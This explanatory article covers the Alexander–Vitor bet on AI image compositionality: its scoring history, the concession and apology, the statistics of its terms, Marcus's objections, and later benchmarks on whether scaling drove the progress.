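| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 (later withdrawn) |
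| September 2022 | Imagen | Surge's raters | 1, with a tie on the llama |
| September 2022 | Parti | Alexander | 2 |
| September 2022 | Stable Diffusion | Alexander | 0 |
| September 2022 | Midjourney | A reader | 0 |
| Around New Year 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Mowshowitz, from two pictures per prompt | 1, and 1 arguable |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Chen and Surge's raters | 2 |
| January 2024 | Midjourney | Chen and Surge's raters | 0 |
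| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | The person who posted the pictures | 4 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander, in 2025 | 3 |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Alexander | 5 |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Gwern | A win, with no separate score |
| July 2025 | FLUX.1 | A reader | Failed nearly all |

### Vitor's concession and Alexander's apology

Alexander announced on July 8, 2025 that he had won, and ended the post by asking Vitor to email him about the $100. Once again, he hadn't consulted Vitor before publishing.

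Vitor wrote "I concede the bet" in the comments on Astral Codex Ten, then explained how unpleasant the first announcement had been for him. He had woken up one day in 2022 to find hundreds of comments treating the bet as finished, though nobody had asked whether he agreed. He had no blog or AI company behind him and found it hard to push back against the social pressure. At the time he responded mildly and tried to work out whether he was wrong, but he grew more resentful later. He had expected Alexander to treat him as a peer and try to understand his view, but came to feel that he was "just a prop" for producing more blog posts.

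Vitor also complained that Alexander had apologized to "a bunch of famous people" but never to him. The 2022 retraction did include an apology to Vitor, but Alexander had published it without contacting him, which was much of Vitor's objection.

Vitor also disputed Alexander's claim that the two had agreed to substitute robots, saying Alexander had made the change on his own. The record from 2022 supports Vitor, though Alexander may have remembered Vitor's mild reaction at the time as consent. The substitution did not affect the final result, because generators no longer needed it.

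Vitor thought he had been too pessimistic about progress, "but not by a lot". He said he would have won if they had set a two-year limit. The scores support this, since nobody had reported more than two passes by June 2024, apart from the claim Alexander withdrew.

Alexander apologized within days, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390*. He admitted that he had "slightly shifted terms to deal with model limitations", and had claimed victory, retracted the claim, apologized for it and claimed victory again, all without consulting Vitor. He called this bad behavior. He said he had been so excited about figuring things out about AI that he lost sight of having "a real bet against a real person".

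## Does the win show that scaling solves compositionality?

The win does not show that scaling solves compositionality. GPT-4o's pictures show that three years of ordinary progress were enough for scenes as complicated as the bet's. But AI companies changed much more than the size of their image generators in those years, and the best generators of 2026 still fail most of researchers' hardest prompts.

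### How much luck did the rules allow?

Suppose each image is right with probability q. All ten images for a prompt are wrong with probability (1 − q)^10, so the prompt passes with probability 1 − (1 − q)^10. If the images are independent and the five prompts are equally hard, a generator's chance of winning rises very quickly:

| Chance that one image is right | Chance of passing one prompt | Chance of passing at least three of five |
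| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 40% | 32% |
| 10% | 65% | 77% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% |

A generator that got four pictures out of five wrong would therefore almost certainly win. Requiring a scene to be correct "in every particular" makes winning harder, because it lowers q. If a scene has eight details and the generator gets each one right 90% of the time, only 43% of its pictures are entirely right.

In practice the prompts weren't equally hard, and ten attempts don't help much with a scene the generator almost never gets right, so the rules were less generous than they look in the table. DALL-E 3 got 22% of its pictures right in Surge's January 2024 test. By the formula it should have won more than 99% of the time, but nearly all its successes were on the cat prompt.

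Luck is even less likely to explain the June 2025 result, when GPT-4o drew all five scenes on the first try. A generator with a 20% chance on each picture would get all five right about once in 3,000 attempts, and one with a 50% chance would do so once in 32. This evidence comes from one reader's pictures, judged by Alexander, but it suggests that GPT-4o could draw such scenes fairly reliably.

### Marcus's statistical objections

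Marcus complained in 2022 that no schoolchild gets ten tries at every exam question, and that five questions are too few, since a penny comes up heads five times in a row once in 32 tries. The comparison is too harsh, because a penny lands heads half the time, while a generator that ignored sentence structure would rarely get one of these scenes completely right. A few correct pictures show that a generator can sometimes do the task, but not how often it would succeed on other scenes.

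Marcus's complaint about trying several models is stronger. By his count, Alexander had run five models and celebrated the best result. If three generators each had only a 5% chance of getting a picture right, at least one would reach three passes 69% of the time. Marcus also noted that Alexander hadn't checked whether Imagen failed at anything DALL-E 2 could draw, which is the bias Davis had found in the GPT-3 retests.

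The bet's terms were good enough to settle who won the $100. Vitor had accepted the five prompts, the ten images and Alexander's right to choose the generator. The two men also fixed the prompts and the pass mark three years ahead, so Alexander couldn't pick favorable ones later. But Alexander opened his 2025 victory post on Astral Codex Ten by describing the bet as being about whether AI "would master image compositionality", and five prompts can't establish that.

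Marcus thought Alexander should have used Winoground. *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) presents 400 puzzles, each with two captions and two photographs. In one puzzle, the captions are "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". The model scores how well each caption fits each photograph, and it has to score the right pairings higher. Each puzzle has four possible pairings, hence Marcus's figure of 1,600 items.

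Winoground is much more careful than Alexander's five prompts, but it tests whether a model can match captions to existing pictures. Imagen generates pictures rather than scoring existing ones, so Google would have had to adapt the test. Even then, a bad result wouldn't have shown that Imagen couldn't draw the scenes in the bet.

A larger drawing test, DrawBench, existed by then. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced Imagen, described the test's 200 prompts in 11 categories. Some of the prompts came from an analysis of DALL-E 2 by Marcus, Davis and Scott Aaronson. Raters compared eight pictures from each generator and strongly preferred Imagen to DALL-E 2 on how well the pictures matched the text. This is better evidence of progress than the bet provided in 2022, though Google made both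 Imagen and the test, and raters can prefer one picture to another when both are wrong.

### Had GPT-4o memorized the prompts?

In 2025 Marcus accepted that Alexander had won but accused him of a "motte and bailey", meaning proving a mild claim and then taking credit for a much bolder one. Marcus wrote that he had stayed out of the bet because generators can memorize anything and a company can add training data to fix any known problem. He suspected data contamination because the five prompts had been on a popular blog for three years.

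Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on these scenes. The published prompts wouldn't have helped much on their own, because a generator also needs matching pictures to learn from, and few existed before a generator could draw them. DALL-E 3 and FLUX.1 still failed most of the prompts well over a year after Alexander published them. Training on these scenes would have taken deliberate work, which is what Marcus meant by "large armies of subcontractors".

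Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten that GPT-4o also succeeds on other prompts of about the same difficulty, and pointed to a reader's example. Marcus himself had reported another success, in which GPT-4o put a red basketball on top of a blue frisbee held by a scientist in a nightclub. Two examples aren't many, but they make it less likely that GPT-4o won just by memorizing five scenes.

GPT-4o did much worse on a harder request. Marcus asked for a row of characters on a stage: a person with one arm, a dog with five legs, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey, and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. GPT-4o failed four times in a row. On the first try, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads, and the bicycle had one wheel. GPT-4o also misread its own picture when he asked it to find the mistakes.

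Marcus concluded that the model does well on prompts people have already discussed and less well on new ones. But his new prompt was also far more complicated. It had five groups of figures that each had something odd about them, while none of the bet's scenes has more than two figures. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the model did worse because the prompt was new or because it was harder, though the frisbee picture suggests that difficulty was the main problem.

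Alexander had already published a similar failure on Astral Codex Ten. He asked GPT-4o for a fox wearing lipstick, with a red basketball under its arm and a raven on its shoulder, reading a newspaper that announced his victory. The raven was supposed to have a key in its mouth. GPT-4o didn't get it quite right, even though most of these details came from the bet's prompts.

He compared this to a person trying to remember a long request after hearing it once. AI models, he wrote, can multiply two-digit numbers "in their head" but not three-digit ones, and people fail at about the same point. He expected the problem to go away when a model could plan, draw part of the picture, check the prompt and continue. He admitted that he couldn't prove this, and that the model can access the prompt the whole time.

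In 2022 Marcus had used almost the same example to argue the opposite. Google's Minerva could multiply two-digit numbers but not four-digit ones, and he concluded that it had no abstract idea of multiplication. The failure alone can't settle whether it did, because people who know the rule also make mistakes when multiplying long numbers. But people can use pencil and paper, so the more useful question is whether image generators improve with some equivalent.

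### What larger tests found

In *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*, Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested DALL-E 3 on 75 simple prompts, such as a tiger chasing a rabbit. They made ten pictures for each prompt and asked people which ones matched it. DALL-E 3 beat DALL-E 2 on every relation. For "in", "on" and "near", the average share of people who accepted a picture rose from under 40% with DALL-E 2 to over 80% with DALL-E 3.

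The scores fell when Fu and colleagues reversed the roles in 30 of the prompts, so that the rabbit chased the tiger. The drop was large for "chasing", "in" and "on". DALL-E 3 also did badly on most combinations of two relations, such as a spoon tied to a box that is near a cylinder. They suspected that its training data had fewer scenes like the reversed ones. But when they measured how plausible each sentence was, the correlation with people's ratings was only 0.09, so plausibility explained very little. They also kept GPT-4 from rewriting the prompts first, as it sometimes does, so ordinary users may have had better results.

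Newer generators have nearly solved the simple cases. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) had people regrade results on GenEval, an older benchmark whose prompts have at most two kinds of object, and found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got 96.7% right. They then wrote 800 harder prompts with three to ten details each, counting every object, attribute, relation and number as a detail. One of the longest is "seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants".

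The best generator, Qwen-Image, got 85.3% of the details right but only 35.8% of the whole prompts. Most of this gap could come from ordinary errors adding up, since an independent 85.3% chance on every detail would get about 38% of the prompts completely right. The models seem to have a further problem with the longest prompts. The four best averaged close to zero on these, while independent errors would have left them with about 10%.

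Counted the same way, the bet's prompts have roughly six to nine details each, apart from the style, so they weren't especially short. But none of them includes more than one of anything, and Kamath and colleagues found that counting was one of the main weaknesses, along with spatial relations and verbs such as "chasing".

Two tests from 2026 give very different impressions of Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image, also known as Nano Banana Pro. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad, 2026) tested models on the 48 hardest of about 7,000 descriptions of real photographs. Nano Banana Pro scored 84.8 out of 100, followed by FLUX.2 with 82.3, Ideogram 3.0 with 65.7 and Hunyuan 3.0 with 63.3. The top two models lost points mostly for wrong counts and distorted shapes.

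In *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026), the same model got a strict score of only 23.9 out of 100, though it still came first among the image generators. The first test gives partial credit. FLUX.2 got 50 points on a prompt for a car-shaped mailbox, even though its mailbox wasn't shaped like a car. *GenOlympiad*'s strict score requires every hard condition to be right, and Hu, Bell and Zheng made its 801 prompts as hard as they could. Many test much more than compositionality, such as a prompt for 23 dice that add up to 131.

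Scores on GenOlympiad have also risen steadily. GPT-Image-1, the version of GPT-4o's image generator that OpenAI sells to developers, scored 5.2, which puts the generator that won the bet near the bottom of the scale. Its successors scored 6.0, 10.2 and, most recently, 14.9.

### Was size what changed?

A likely reason for DALL-E 2's trouble is its text encoder, the part that turns a prompt into numbers that guide the picture. DALL-E 2 used CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures. Thrush and colleagues tested CLIP and other models, and none did much better than chance. Fu and colleagues cite research showing that CLIP could combine concepts within a single object but not reliably across several.

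Imagen's text encoder was T5-XXL, a 4.6-billion-parameter language model trained only on text. Saharia and colleagues also tried smaller encoders and found that larger ones made the pictures match their prompts better. Enlarging the encoder helped much more than enlarging the part of the model that generates images. This is good evidence for scaling, and for Alexander's guess that a slightly better language model would fix most of DALL-E 2's mistakes.

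Imagen's developers also compared design choices. The text encoders T5-XXL and CLIP did about equally well on simple captions, but raters preferred the images made with T5-XXL in all 11 DrawBench categories. T5-XXL differs from CLIP in its training data as well as its size, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of either. Imagen also did much better when its image generator had access to the encoding of each word than when it received a single average for the whole prompt. Averaging loses much of the information about which words go together.

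Parti instead produced a picture piece by piece, much as a language model produces text. Google's paper on it, *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (2022), reports that pictures matched their prompts increasingly well as the model grew to 20 billion parameters. Again, scaling helped without a change of design. But neither Imagen nor Parti won the bet in 2022.

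OpenAI then changed several things at once. It trained DALL-E 3 on detailed captions that another model had written, instead of the short and often unhelpful ones on the web. For GPT-4o, it built image generation into the language model, whereas ChatGPT had previously passed prompts to DALL-E 3. OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of these models, so outsiders can't work out how much of the improvement came from scaling.

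Rewriting the prompt can make a big difference even when the image generator stays the same. Kamath and colleagues had GPT-4o expand their prompts, and FLUX.1's share of fully correct pictures rose from 15.3% to 29.5%. Hu and colleagues had a newer language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrite prompts for GPT-Image-2.5, and the image generator's strict score rose from 14.9 to 33.0. Its score rose from 6.5 to 55.8 on prompts that require a hidden calculation, like the one with the dice, but fell from 18.4 to 12.5 on spatial reasoning.

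This supports part of Alexander's explanation, since a generator does better when something else plans the image first. It also makes "scaling" harder to define. The image generator stayed the same size, but the rewriter was a strong language model, and companies had made language models stronger partly by scaling them. A weaker rewriter, PromptEnhancer, barely improved the results.

Abdoli and colleagues argue that exact counts are hard for these systems regardless of scale, because nothing in their design explicitly represents a condition like "exactly four objects", but they didn't test this by varying model size. On GenOlympiad's questions about quantity and precision, OpenAI's generators improved from 2.7 with GPT-Image-1 to 13.2 with GPT-Image-2.5, so performance can improve, though 13.2 is still very low. GenOlympiad's results don't show much about the effect of size either. The three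 versions of Sana, a small open model, scored 1.2, 1.4 and 1.0 in order of increasing size, from 0.6 to 4.8 billion parameters, but scores this close to zero wouldn't reveal a modest improvement.

GPT-6 Astra got the highest score on GenOlympiad, 40.5, by writing a program to draw each picture, though the results were less attractive than the best generators' pictures. Marcus could cite this method as some support for his long-held view that AI needs explicit symbols, since programs are made of them. But GPT-6 Astra is a large language model, and it wrote the programs without any hand-built system for arranging scenes. This is closer to what Alexander predicted in 2022, when he argued that a large enough network could develop such reasoning on its own.

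### Letting a critic choose the prompts

Marcus ended his 2025 article by offering Alexander another bet. He had found half a dozen clear failures of compositionality in GPT-4o in less than an hour, and he predicted that finding them would be just as easy at the end of 2027, because he thought the weakness was built into large language models.

Alexander had already created a Manifold prediction market, *In 2028, will Gary Marcus still be able to get LLMs to...*, on the similar question of whether chatbots will still make glaring mistakes. It resolves yes if Marcus, or someone in his role, can find three extremely obvious questions that an average teenager could certainly answer but that a leading chatbot gets wrong at least half the time. "Bizarre hacking-like tricks" don't count. The price was 43% when the market had 353 traders, and Accrue's *Manifold Creator* lists it at 40% with 385.

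The market is about chatbots, so it wouldn't directly settle anything about pictures. Its terms are also vague. Traders have argued over which tricks are too bizarre, and over the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. Marcus had said a bright seven-year-old could solve it with eight discs. One trader tried it and made no mistakes, but found it so tedious that he doubted an average teenager would finish.

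Choosing the questions later largely prevents contamination, since a company can't train on a question nobody has asked yet. But it gives the critic an advantage much like the one Alexander got from ten images per prompt. If a model answered 99% of obvious questions correctly, a critic who tried 300 would still expect to find three failures. Requiring the chatbot to fail at least half the time rules out one-off slips, but the critic can still search for as long as he likes. If Marcus can't find three such questions in 2028, that will be strong evidence that chatbots have become reliable on easy questions. But finding three wouldn't show whether the failures are common or extremely rare.
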